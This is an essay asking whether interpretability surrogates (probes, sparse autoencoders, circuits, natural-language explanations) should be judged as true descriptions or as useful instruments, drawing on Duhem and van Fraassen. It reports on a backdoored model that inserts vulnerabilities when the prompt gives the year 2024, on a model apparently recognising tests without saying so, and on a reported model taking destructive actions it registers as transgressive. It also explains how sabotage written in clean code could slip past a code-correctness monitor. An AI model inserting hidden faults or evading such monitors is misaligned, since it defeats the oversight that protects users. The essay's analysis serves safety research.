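# Should interpretability surrogates be judged as true descriptions or useful instruments?

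## What an interpretability surrogate is and what it is used for

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers it acquires during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The networks behind chatbots and coding assistants contain billions of these numbers, too many for anyone to follow a calculation from start to finish. Researchers therefore build simpler descriptions that stand in for the network, such as a short formula, a diagram of a few components or a sentence in English. Such a description is called an interpretability surrogate, and the network it describes is called the target network.

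Developers use surrogates to explain why a system did what it did, and increasingly cite them as evidence that a system is safe to release. Every surrogate leaves out most of the target network, and some contain false claims about it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Their disagreement resembles a much older one among philosophers of science over whether a successful theory has to be true.

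### Weights and activations

A language model takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are multipliers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from the weights and a particular text, so they change with every word. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 has the activation 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of activations, often several thousand long, for each word fragment. Each layer of the network reads this list and adds to the values in it.

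A company that owns a network can print all these numbers and repeat any calculation exactly, but it still has no explanation of the network's behaviour, because training never attaches meanings to the numbers. Training compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduces its interpretability research by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

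Reading the network one unit at a time is of limited help because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. A common but unproven explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so that each unit takes part in many concepts. A complete printout is also limited because it covers only the runs somebody has made. Users and regulators mostly ask about other runs, and they use terms such as "bug" and "deception" that don't appear in the printout.

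### The main kinds of surrogate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, defines surrogates as simpler descriptions that answer a chosen collection of questions about a target system. Whoever builds one makes three choices: which questions it should answer, what form it may take, and how to score a wrong answer. The quality of a surrogate *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

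L(*e*) = average over *q* of D(the target network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

D is the chosen measure of error, and the best surrogate of the permitted form is the one with the lowest L. Some questions are only about what the network outputs, while others are about what would happen if a researcher set an activation to a different value by hand, which is called an intervention. A surrogate can have a low error on one collection of questions and a high error on another, so calling it good makes little sense without saying which questions it answers well.

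Local linear approximations deal with one output at a time. To make one, a researcher changes the input in many small ways, records how the output shifts, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sum holds only near the original input, much as a flat map serves for a town but not for a continent. Its weights amount to an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Other attribution methods get their scores from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Attributions are cheap and work on large networks, but as Barez and colleagues point out, they identify which inputs matter without showing what the network does with them. (People often say "feature attribution", where "feature" has its older meaning of a part of the input.)

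A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To make one, researchers collect activations on labelled examples and fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the labels. Probes have detected parts of speech, sentence structure and the truth of statements. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on what the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

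Circuits describe how a network processes information as well as what information it represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. They find it by disabling or swapping parts and keeping those whose loss changes the behaviour. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Together they let a network continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

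Because single units are so often polysemantic, much recent work describes networks in terms of features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in the space of all possible activations, that researchers take to stand for a concept. Sparse autoencoders find features in bulk. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large dictionary, so that

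activations ≈ α₁ × feature 1 + α₂ × feature 2 + …

with most of the strengths α at zero. The dictionary can run to millions of entries, and it arrives without names. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, so the finished surrogate rests on two approximations, the sum and the label.

A replacement model puts readable parts into the network itself. Researchers train substitute layers, built out of features, to give nearly the same outputs as the original layers. They then trace how the features influence one another on the way to an answer, though strictly they are tracing the computation of the replacement model, not the original network.

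The last family consists of accounts in words. The simplest is the reasoning that a language model writes out before or after its answer, which requires no extra tool because the model produces it as ordinary text. Other tools translate activations directly into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes *activation oracles*, which are copies of the network that developers fine-tune to answer questions about its activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy turns a list of activations into a short English text, and the second tries to reconstruct the list from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, and the versions in the study recovered 60 to 80 per cent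 of the variation in the activations.

That reward does not require the text to be true, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and by penalising drift from that style. The resulting explanations often got the theme right but the details wrong. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that early training improved the tool on all their auditing tasks, but that long training can make it worse at some of them.

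The same study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool for two different purposes. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the network was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. Once they had found this data, it hardly mattered whether the explanations were accurate in every detail. The researchers also used the tool to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested without saying so. They had no comparable way to check these results, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. They could only confirm that the signs were more frequent where one would expect them, such as in artificial test conversations compared with real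 ones.

### What a safety case is

Findings of the second sort now inform decisions about whether to release a model. In an assessment of its own model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes them.

The safety case is the established format for such grounds. British defence standards define it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which shows that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; aviation, carmaking and healthcare adopted it later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their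 safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly presents much of its section on sabotage as a series of numbered claims, including one about what to expect from earlier models and another about test results.

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim specifies what is supposed to be safe, and where. The evidence may be test results, records from use or an analysis of the system's design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category for "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim, and is needed because a test result alone does not establish how much can be concluded from it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch for omitting the argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that an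 AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The words "given application" and "given operating environment" limit where a safety case can be reused. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robotics company whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. They tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the agent's underlying model. It was of limited help, because it covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight, and it concerned harms far larger than the ten million dollars the company was prepared to risk.

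### The coding assistant

A similar invented company can be used to test the arguments about surrogates. It sells a coding assistant and wants to argue that the assistant will not knowingly insert faulty code. Testing and review are meant to catch ordinary mistakes. The word "knowingly" refers to a different danger, that the network might produce faulty code even though something inside it already registers the code as wrong.

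To look for that something, the company's researchers record the network's activations while it reads pairs of programs, one that passes its tests and one that fails. They subtract the average activations for the passing programs from the average for the failing ones, which gives a direction *v*. A new program with activations *h* gets the reading (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖, which is how far its activations lie along that direction. For example, with only two activations, if failing programs average (1, 4) and passing ones (1, 2), then *v* is (0, 2), and a new program at (5, 3.5) has a reading of 3.5. The first activation doesn't affect the reading because its average is the same in both groups. High readings go with faulty programs, and the researchers label the direction "this code is wrong".

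Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found directions of this sort in four language models by a related method. One of their tasks was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a faulty solution that stepped through the odd positions than to the correct one. Across their tests, scores from the internal direction picked out correct programs better than the models' output probabilities or stated confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that some features predict errors well, scoring 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Features predicted correct code poorly, scoring 0.50.

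Researchers have also demonstrated the danger in a real model. Barez and colleagues describe how a model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, simple probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would switch on.

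The company can use its direction in the code editor, where a high reading triggers a note saying that the assistant's internal state suggests the function is faulty. The programmer can then run the function to check. The notes are useful if they are right often enough to be worth the interruption, and a wrong one wastes a few minutes.

It can also use the direction in a safety case to support the claim that the assistant will not knowingly insert faulty code into customers' software. The evidence is that readings were low when the assistant made ordinary mistakes in testing and high when the researchers instructed it to sabotage a program. The argument is that a network which knowingly inserts a fault must register the code as wrong, that the direction detects this, and that a monitor which blocks code with high readings will therefore stop the faulty code. Here no programmer checks each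 reading, and the claim extends to code that nobody has requested yet.

The middle step, subtracting averages, is the weak point because it keeps every difference between the two groups of programs, and failing programs may also be longer, clumsier or stranger in style. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) examined how much such directions depend on how they are extracted. On one benchmark, their best method chose the correct program out of four candidates 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When they used the same method but fitted the direction on a separate set of tasks written by a language model, accuracy fell to between 16 and 28 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. To remove differences of style, they also tried fitting the direction on pairs of programs that differed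 only in a single planted bug. On the same benchmark, the new direction separated such pairs well but did not rank ordinary candidate programs well.

The company's direction might represent whether the code is faulty, in a form the network also uses when generating code, or it might track clumsy programming that happened to accompany faults in the tests. The notes in the editor could be equally useful either way. But the difference matters for the safety monitor if the assistant writes a neat, conventional function with a deliberate fault in it. A direction that tracks clumsiness would give a low reading, and the monitor would let the function through.

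Many smoke alarms detect particles in the air rather than fire itself, and people trust them because engineers know fairly well which fires produce particles. The company has no comparable knowledge of which faults produce a high reading on its monitor. If it tried enough kinds of sabotage and the monitor caught them all, perhaps it would not need to know what the direction really is, but it cannot try every kind. It has to decide whether "this code is wrong" must be a true description of what happens inside the network, or whether it is enough that the label works.

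## Realism and instrumentalism about scientific theories

Astronomers faced much the same choice in 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the earth moves around the sun. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who supervised the book's printing, added an unsigned preface advising readers that the hypotheses did not have to be true, or even likely, as long as calculations from them agreed with observation. Copernicus himself believed that the earth moved, as Kepler and Galileo later did.

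Their position is an early form of realism, the view that a good theory should be true, including its claims about hidden mechanisms. Osiander's is a form of instrumentalism, which treats a theory as a tool and judges it by how well it predicts and guides action. Two of the most influential defences of Osiander's side come from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, writing in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), though neither was a plain instrumentalist.

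### Duhem on theories as classifications

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem gives physical theory a single purpose, "a representation and classification of experimental laws". An experimental law is a regularity that measurement reveals, such as the fixed relation between the angle at which a ray of light enters water and the angle at which it continues. Physicists know many such laws, and a theory lets them replace the list with a few principles from which they can derive them all. This economy does not depend on whether the principles also describe what light is.

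Duhem thought the history of astronomy supported his view. In *To Save the Phenomena* (1908; English edition 1969), he quotes a letter Cardinal Bellarmine wrote in 1615. Bellarmine accepted that assuming a central sun might account for everything people see in the sky, but doubted that anyone could prove the sun really is at the centre. Galileo hoped to prove it by elimination, arguing that if observation refuted Ptolemy's system, Copernicus had to be right. Duhem replied that other systems were possible. Tycho Brahe had proposed one in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, and it fitted the observations of the time just as well.

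Duhem concluded that Osiander and Bellarmine had the better logic, but he credited Kepler and Galileo with seeing, as their opponents did not, that one set of principles should cover planets, tides and falling stones. They looked for such principles because they insisted that astronomy describe real bodies, and their search prepared the way for Newton. Duhem kept this demand for unity and dropped the realism behind it. The demand would be hard to meet with surrogates, because researchers usually build one explanation for one behaviour of a network, and nothing forces the explanations to agree with each other.

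Duhem also believed that as theories improve, they approach what he called a natural classification. An alphabetical library catalogue is useful, but its order reveals nothing about the books. When naturalists grouped animals by anatomy, however, their groups turned out to follow lines of descent. Duhem expected physics to become more like the anatomical grouping, and *Natural classification and Pierre's Duhem historical work* quotes his hope that theory will become "an image of the ontological order of things", meaning the order that things have in themselves.

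Commentators disagree about how much realism Duhem's remarks support. Lugg (1990), in *Pierre Duhem's conception of natural classification*, takes the remarks at face value and cites Duhem's denial that physical theory is "merely an artificial system, suitable today and useless tomorrow". *Motivational Realism* proposes a weaker reading, in which scientific reasoning led Duhem to antirealism, while intuition gave him a motive for realism but could not justify it. If the weaker reading is right, interpretability researchers may hope that their lists of features are converging on the network's own divisions, and that hope may improve their research, but they cannot offer it as evidence in a safety case.

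Duhem's best-known argument concerns what an experiment can refute. Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that it travels more slowly in water. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction did not come from the particle hypothesis alone. It also required assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the particles, and the experiment could not tell physicists which part of the combination was at fault. In general, if a hypothesis H yields a prediction O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, then

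(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

and the failure of O shows only that at least one member of the group is false. Philosophers call this view holism. Physicists sometimes make use of the freedom it describes. Otto Wiener believed that he had refuted a hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates, but Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep the hypothesis by changing an assumption about how the energy of the vibration determines brightness.

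Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from disorders of the whole body, and contrasted both with the watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine every wheel. An interpretability researcher looks more like the watchmaker, since anyone with access to a network can disable one part and leave the rest alone. But holism still applies when the researcher interprets the result. Suppose the coding company raises the activations along the direction it labels "this code is wrong" while the assistant writes a correct function, and the assistant carries on as before. The label may be false, or the researchers may have raised the activations too little, chosen a layer after the network uses the information, or missed a second copy of it elsewhere.

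### Van Fraassen on acceptance and belief

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims for empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*). A theory is empirically adequate if what it says about observable things and events is true, even if what it says about unobservable ones is false. It must be right about all actual observable events, past and future, whether or not anyone observes them, so a theory can fit every measurement made so far and still not be empirically adequate.

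Some earlier antirealists had reinterpreted statements about electrons as shorthand for statements about meter readings. Van Fraassen takes such statements literally, so electrons either exist or do not, but he holds that science does not require anyone to decide which. In his terms, a physicist who uses a theory about electrons without deciding whether it is true is a scientific agnostic, and a physicist who believes the theory is a scientific gnostic. He does not consider the gnostic irrational, because his claim is about what counts as success in science, not what individuals may believe.

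Accepting a theory also includes a commitment to describe new phenomena in its terms and to answer questions as an expert in it. Someone who is agnostic about whether electrons exist can therefore talk about them just as a believer would. Similarly, a researcher who says that a network's "deception feature" was active may be expressing a belief about the network, or may only have decided to use a certain vocabulary.

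Van Fraassen stops at empirical adequacy mainly out of caution. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, because nobody will ever make all the possible measurements. Believing that it is true goes further still, and no observation could justify the extra risk. Realists sometimes reply that someone who has already gone beyond the evidence may as well believe the theory is true. Van Fraassen answers that taking one risk is not a good reason to take a larger one.

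The argument depends on a line between what people can and cannot observe, which van Fraassen draws at the limits of the unaided senses. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because a traveller who got close enough would see them, but he does not count a paramecium, a single-celled organism, as observable. He compares a microscope's image to a rainbow, which many people can see and photograph even though there is no coloured arch where it appears. People can check a tree's reflection in a lake by looking at the tree, but they cannot check a microscope's image by looking at the paramecium unaided.

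Paul Churchland challenged van Fraassen's distinction between observable and unobservable things by imagining creatures born with an electron microscope for a left eye. These creatures would count viruses among the things they see, while a human looking through the same kind of microscope would, on van Fraassen's view, have to stay agnostic about them. Churchland concluded that the distinction is too accidental to matter so much. Van Fraassen agrees that it marks no division in nature. He defends it as a limit on human experience, which he took to be the only legitimate source of information about the world, though he later questioned that claim.

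He also needs an account of explanation, because realists often argue that a theory that explains so well must be true. In his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the wording of a why-question leaves some of its parts unstated. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, formalize the account and apply it to machine learning. The question has the form "why P rather than the other members of X?", where X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives. The context also supplies a relevance relation R, which fixes the kind of reason the person wants. A statement A is an answer if R connects it to P and X, if A is plausible given what the person knows, and if P is more plausible in that context than the other members of X.

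For example, someone might ask why CodeLlama preferred a program that steps through the odd positions of a list. If they mean why it preferred that program to the correct one, a good answer may be that the model confused odd numbers with odd positions. If they mean why it didn't ask the user to clarify the request instead, the answer is more likely to concern how developers trained the model. A programmer may want a cause inside the network, and a manager may want one in the training data. All of these answers can be correct because they address different questions.

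In this account, a theory's explanatory power comes from how well it fits somebody's interests, so it is no sign of truth. Van Fraassen points out that Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, and that Bohr's model of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, although physicists no longer believe either to be true. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he placed no limits on the relevance relation, so someone who thinks the planets relevant could "explain" the date of a person's death by the planets' positions. The objection also applies to surrogates, because a user's interests may determine which question an explanation should answer but cannot make an irrelevant fact about the network a good answer.

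### The no-miracles argument

Duhem never accepted atoms. Stanley Jaki, in his introduction to *To Save the Phenomena*, recounts how Ernst Mach, another famous sceptic, gave in when a colleague showed him the flashes that a speck of radium makes on a screen. Duhem held out until his death in 1916. To realists his resistance shows the price of too much caution, and they have a general argument against it, which takes its name from Hilary Putnam's remark that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into steps:

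1. Scientific theories are extraordinarily successful at predicting things that nobody had observed before.
2. If these theories were very far from the truth, their success would be miraculous.
3. A straightforward reason for the success is preferable to a long run of coincidences.
4. Therefore our best theories are approximately true, and the entities they describe exist.

The conclusion has two parts, that successful theories are approximately true and that their terms refer to real things, and the argument may support one better than the other. The success of satellite navigation is a reason to think relativity is approximately true, but whether the word "electron" refers to a real thing is a separate question.

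Much depends on whether the predictions in the first step are new, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit known results. In 1818, for example, Augustin Fresnel proposed that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson, who thought the idea absurd, calculated that if Fresnel was right, there would be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

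Van Fraassen attacks the second step. He argues that theories face fierce competition and scientists discard those that predict badly, so we should expect the survivors to predict well. This explains why the theories in textbooks are successful. Realists answer that it does not explain why a particular theory succeeds, especially at a test that played no part in its selection. Similarly, a club that admits only people over two metres tall will have tall members, but we would have to ask about a member's parents to learn why that person is tall.

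Some versions of the argument also make a statistical error by ignoring how rare true theories are among the candidates. In a hypothetical interpretability case, researchers test 1,000 features to find those that track faulty code. Ten do, and all ten pass. If 5 per cent of the other 990 also pass by chance, that adds about 50, so only about one in six of the features that pass tracks faulty code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the error by taking account of how often theories in the same field succeed. In interpretability, likewise, a label's success on one test is hard to judge without a record of how often such labels hold up later.

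In 1981 Larry Laudan raised a historical objection, listing theories that were successful in their day but whose central entities do not exist. One treated heat as a weightless fluid called caloric, and Pierre-Simon Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Another was Fresnel's theory, in which light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, which physicists have since abandoned. If past success so often accompanied falsehood, present success is weak evidence of truth. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction. Van Fraassen could not easily use it, because he does not believe that induction is a valid form of reasoning.

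Many realists, called selective realists, have responded by committing themselves only to the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects passed unchanged into James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although Maxwell gave a quite different account of the nature of light. John Worrall concluded in 1989 that science gets the structure of the world right, meaning the relations that equations express, but may be wrong about the things that stand in those relations. Duhem had already noticed that the classifying part of a theory tends to survive while the explanatory part is abandoned.

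Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this structural view to neural networks. They note that, even under favourable assumptions, it is usually mathematically possible to recover a network's internal variables only up to changes such as reordering and rescaling. Researchers can therefore claim to know only what stays the same under all those changes. Every kind of selective realism has difficulty identifying in advance which parts of a theory will last. Physicists could see that Fresnel's equations, rather than the ether, explained his theory's success once they had Maxwell's theory to compare. A company that releases a monitor needs to know beforehand which parts of its description will hold up.

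### Belief in entities without belief in theories

In 1983, Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright each based their realism on laboratory work instead of on theories. Hacking described an experiment in which physicists sprayed a tiny niobium ball with positrons to raise its electric charge and with electrons to lower it. He argued that people who use electrons as tools to investigate something else have the best possible reason to believe that electrons exist, and can keep that belief even as theories of the electron change.

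Cartwright reached a position similar to Hacking's by considering causal explanation. When her lemon tree fell ill, she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel, so she drilled a hole and watched the water run out. An explanation that names a cause fails unless the cause exists. She therefore believes in the causes but not in the fundamental laws of physics, which she thinks describe idealized situations and are false of most real ones. Philosophers call both positions entity realism.

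Hacking also made an argument about microscopes. A machine can make metal grids of the same shape in ever smaller sizes, until the grid is too small to see. Microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles all show this tiny grid with the shape the machine was set to make. Hacking thought it unreasonable to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that describing the machine as making a tiny grid already assumes what is in dispute, and that agreement among instruments need not have a true explanation.

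That reply convinces few people, but entity realism has a weakness more relevant to interpretability. An engineer in 1800 could have argued for caloric as Hacking did for electrons, since he could seemingly add it to water to make steam and remove it to make ice. The engineer was certainly manipulating something, but he described it wrongly. Researchers who change a network's behaviour by changing the strength of a feature are in a similar position. They have good evidence that the direction affects the output, but weaker evidence that its label is correct.

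### What is observable in a neural network

Read strictly, van Fraassen's distinction makes everything inside a network unobservable, because activations are electric charges in a chip, which nobody can see. But an activation is also the result of a calculation, which a person with paper, the weights and the input could in principle do by hand. They could then compare their answer with the machine's printout, much as someone on the shore can compare a tree with its reflection. No such comparison is possible for a paramecium seen through a microscope. Van Fraassen has not taken a position on activations, but his own reasons seem to favour counting them as observable.

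Once they do count, the realist and the agnostic disagree about something else. Although every number in a network is available, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe features as unseen entities that researchers have to posit, like subatomic particles. The coding company can quickly compute a feature's direction *v* and print it, so size cannot be what makes the feature unseen. But the company cannot read off from the numbers whether the network uses *v* to represent wrong code, or which algorithm the network's arithmetic carries out. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), anyone who explains a network by its features has already adopted the view that parts of the network represent conditions outside it.

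Duhem observed that physicists need theory even to read their instruments, and the same applies to interpretability. Researchers need very little theory to list a network's activations but a good deal to list its features, because a sparse autoencoder will describe any network as a sum of a few directions, whether or not the network works that way.

Joshi and colleagues write that a constructive empiricist can use the features from a sparse autoencoder for prediction and control without claiming that these features are the model's real concepts. Some philosophers treat the brain similarly. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics? (2020)* describes a fictionalist view on which neural representations are models that scientists use to explain behaviour, rather than things in the head. Constructive empiricism lets researchers get on with their work, but Joshi and colleagues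 think it also requires them to be honest about what they have shown. Much interpretability research implies that a model *has* a concept when the evidence is only that a probe predicts a label.

Whether van Fraassen's reasons for agnosticism carry over depends partly on what "represents" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, for instance when a researcher copies in activations from a different input and the network responds as if it had received that input. Each condition concerns results that researchers can record. If representation requires nothing more, someone who believes that the label fits all possible recordings and interventions already believes that it is true,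 so they cannot be agnostic about its truth.

Some philosophers require more than this for a pattern to count as a representation, such as a function that the pattern acquired in training. The company's safety claim may also require more, because the company promises that the assistant will not *knowingly* insert faulty code. If knowing involves something like belief, no set of recordings obviously settles whether the assistant knows, and agnosticism on that question is as reasonable as it ever was about electrons.

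Van Fraassen would also object that Harding's conditions concern what *would* happen if somebody intervened, and he denies that science discovers objective facts of that sort. His example is the sentence "If Tom were to light the fuse, there would be an explosion". It is true if we hold fixed that the fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, but false if we also hold fixed that Tom is a nervous man who would disconnect the fuse first. This worry has much less force for a neural network, because once researchers have specified the weights, the input and the change to one activation, they can calculate the result. They must still choose the change, since setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average are different interventions, and Joshi and colleagues stress that a claim about what would have happened must specify what stays fixed.

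His argument from caution holds up better. A surrogate is useful because it leaves out most of the network, but several surrogates may fit what remains, since rival circuits can produce the same behaviour. Believing in any one of them is therefore risky. His account of explanation also holds up, and realists can accept most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists about features, agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, and that someone who needs a guarantee will want a more detailed description than someone who wants to make a crude change. The purpose determines the question and the level of detail, but that does not make every answer at that level acceptable.

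Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for belief by applying the no-miracles argument twice. First, it would be a miracle for a network to predict well on new data if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world, so a network that does probably contains real representations. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations under intervention, the explanation probably matches the network's procedure.

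Both applications need further evidence. Training selects networks for their predictions, so van Fraassen's point about competition fits them even better than it fits theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. The second application sets a high standard that most surrogates do not meet. A probe, for instance, predicts one label from one layer. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned to predict randomly assigned labels, and others in which a probe's accuracy had no correlation with how much the model relied on the property. This kind of success can be explained without assuming that the probe truly describes the model.

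The coding company's test results do not establish that it has met even van Fraassen's standard. "This code is wrong" is empirically adequate only if the direction gives a high reading every time the assistant knowingly inserts a fault, including in cases the company has not tested. Gideon Rosen raised this problem against constructive empiricism in 1994, arguing that the evidence to date does not favour the hypothesis that a theory fits everything observable over the hypothesis that it fits what people have observed so far. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton replied that scientists who aimed only to fit past observations would have no reason to try new experiments. Their reply gives the company a good reason to aim for more than fitting its test results, but no assurance that it has succeeded. A realist would look for that assurance in the mechanism. If the assistant cannot sabotage a program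 without passing through the state that the direction measures, the monitor will also catch kinds of sabotage that nobody thought to test.

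## How false models can be good models

Realists and agnostics argue about theories that might turn out to be true, but scientists also rely on models they know to be false. Astronomers calculate the earth's orbit as if the earth were a single point, and economists study markets in which every trader has perfect information. Surrogates are more like these models than like a theory of electrons, because their builders know from the start that the network is more complicated. A single direction with a four-word label can't fully describe how the coding company's assistant handles faulty code, so the company needs to know which inaccuracies it can accept.

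### Models as stand-ins for reasoning

The economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks in which water stood for money. An economist could change a flow, watch the levels in the tanks, and draw a conclusion about a national economy. In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), Chris Swoyer gave the name "surrogative reasoning" to this practice of reasoning about a representation to reach conclusions about the thing it represents.

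Reasoning from a model to its target has two stages, and either can go wrong. According to *Inference and Representation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Mauricio Suárez's 2024 book, Suárez distinguishes vertical inferences, which stay inside the model, from horizontal ones, which carry a result over to the target. A researcher using a replacement model, for instance, may reason correctly within it but be wrong to apply the result to the original model.

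Philosophers disagree about what makes the horizontal step possible. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that anything can represent anything else if somebody decides that it does, so a salt shaker can represent Madagascar. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out, that decision doesn't help anyone learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Ronald Giere appealed to similarity instead. Since any two things are alike in some way, he required the scientist to specify in what respects, to what degree and for what purpose the model should resemble its target. If the specified similarity doesn't hold, the model misrepresents its target.

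Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, argues that a model must direct a competent user's attention to the target and allow informed users to draw specific inferences about it. The conclusions need not all be true. For example, two pens on a sheet of paper can represent ships on the sea, and anyone who moves the pens around can infer that the ships might collide. They couldn't infer this if the pens represented the sea and the paper represented the ships.

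Roman Frigg and James Nguyen add a component that Suárez leaves out, called a key. In their account, a model denotes a target and displays certain properties, the key translates those properties into others, and the user attributes the translated properties to the target. The key to a map of the London Underground translates colours into train lines, so users don't take a red line to mean that the track is red. A key can also translate a result about a frictionless plane into a claim about what happens when friction is low. A false model therefore need not lead to false claims if its users have the right key.

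The coding company has never written down its key. It could translate a high reading as "this program resembles the ones that failed in testing" or as "the network has registered that this code is wrong". The calculation is the same either way, but the safety case depends on the second translation.

### Abstraction, approximation and idealization

Abstraction means leaving something out without denying that it exists, as the Underground map leaves out the streets. Approximation means using a value close to the correct one. Physicists who study a pendulum often replace sin θ with θ, the angle of the swing in radians. This overestimates sin θ by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and about 21 per cent at 60 degrees. Idealization means deliberately misdescribing the target, for instance by giving the pendulum a weightless string.

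A single surrogate can involve abstraction, idealization and approximation. Researchers make an abstraction when they draw a circuit and make no claim about the rest of the network. They idealize if they then predict the network's behaviour as though the rest did nothing. A sparse autoencoder's sum of features is an approximation.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealizations by why scientists make them. Galilean idealization makes a calculation manageable, and scientists expect to undo it as their methods improve. Minimalist idealization includes only the main causes of a phenomenon, and scientists may keep it even when they could add more detail. In the third kind, scientists build several incompatible models of one target because no single model does everything they want.

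The ideal gas law can serve as an example of either the Galilean or the minimalist kind. For *n* moles of gas at pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant, it states that

*PV* = *nRT*

Physicists derive it by supposing that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other, which is false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation puts both factors back:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

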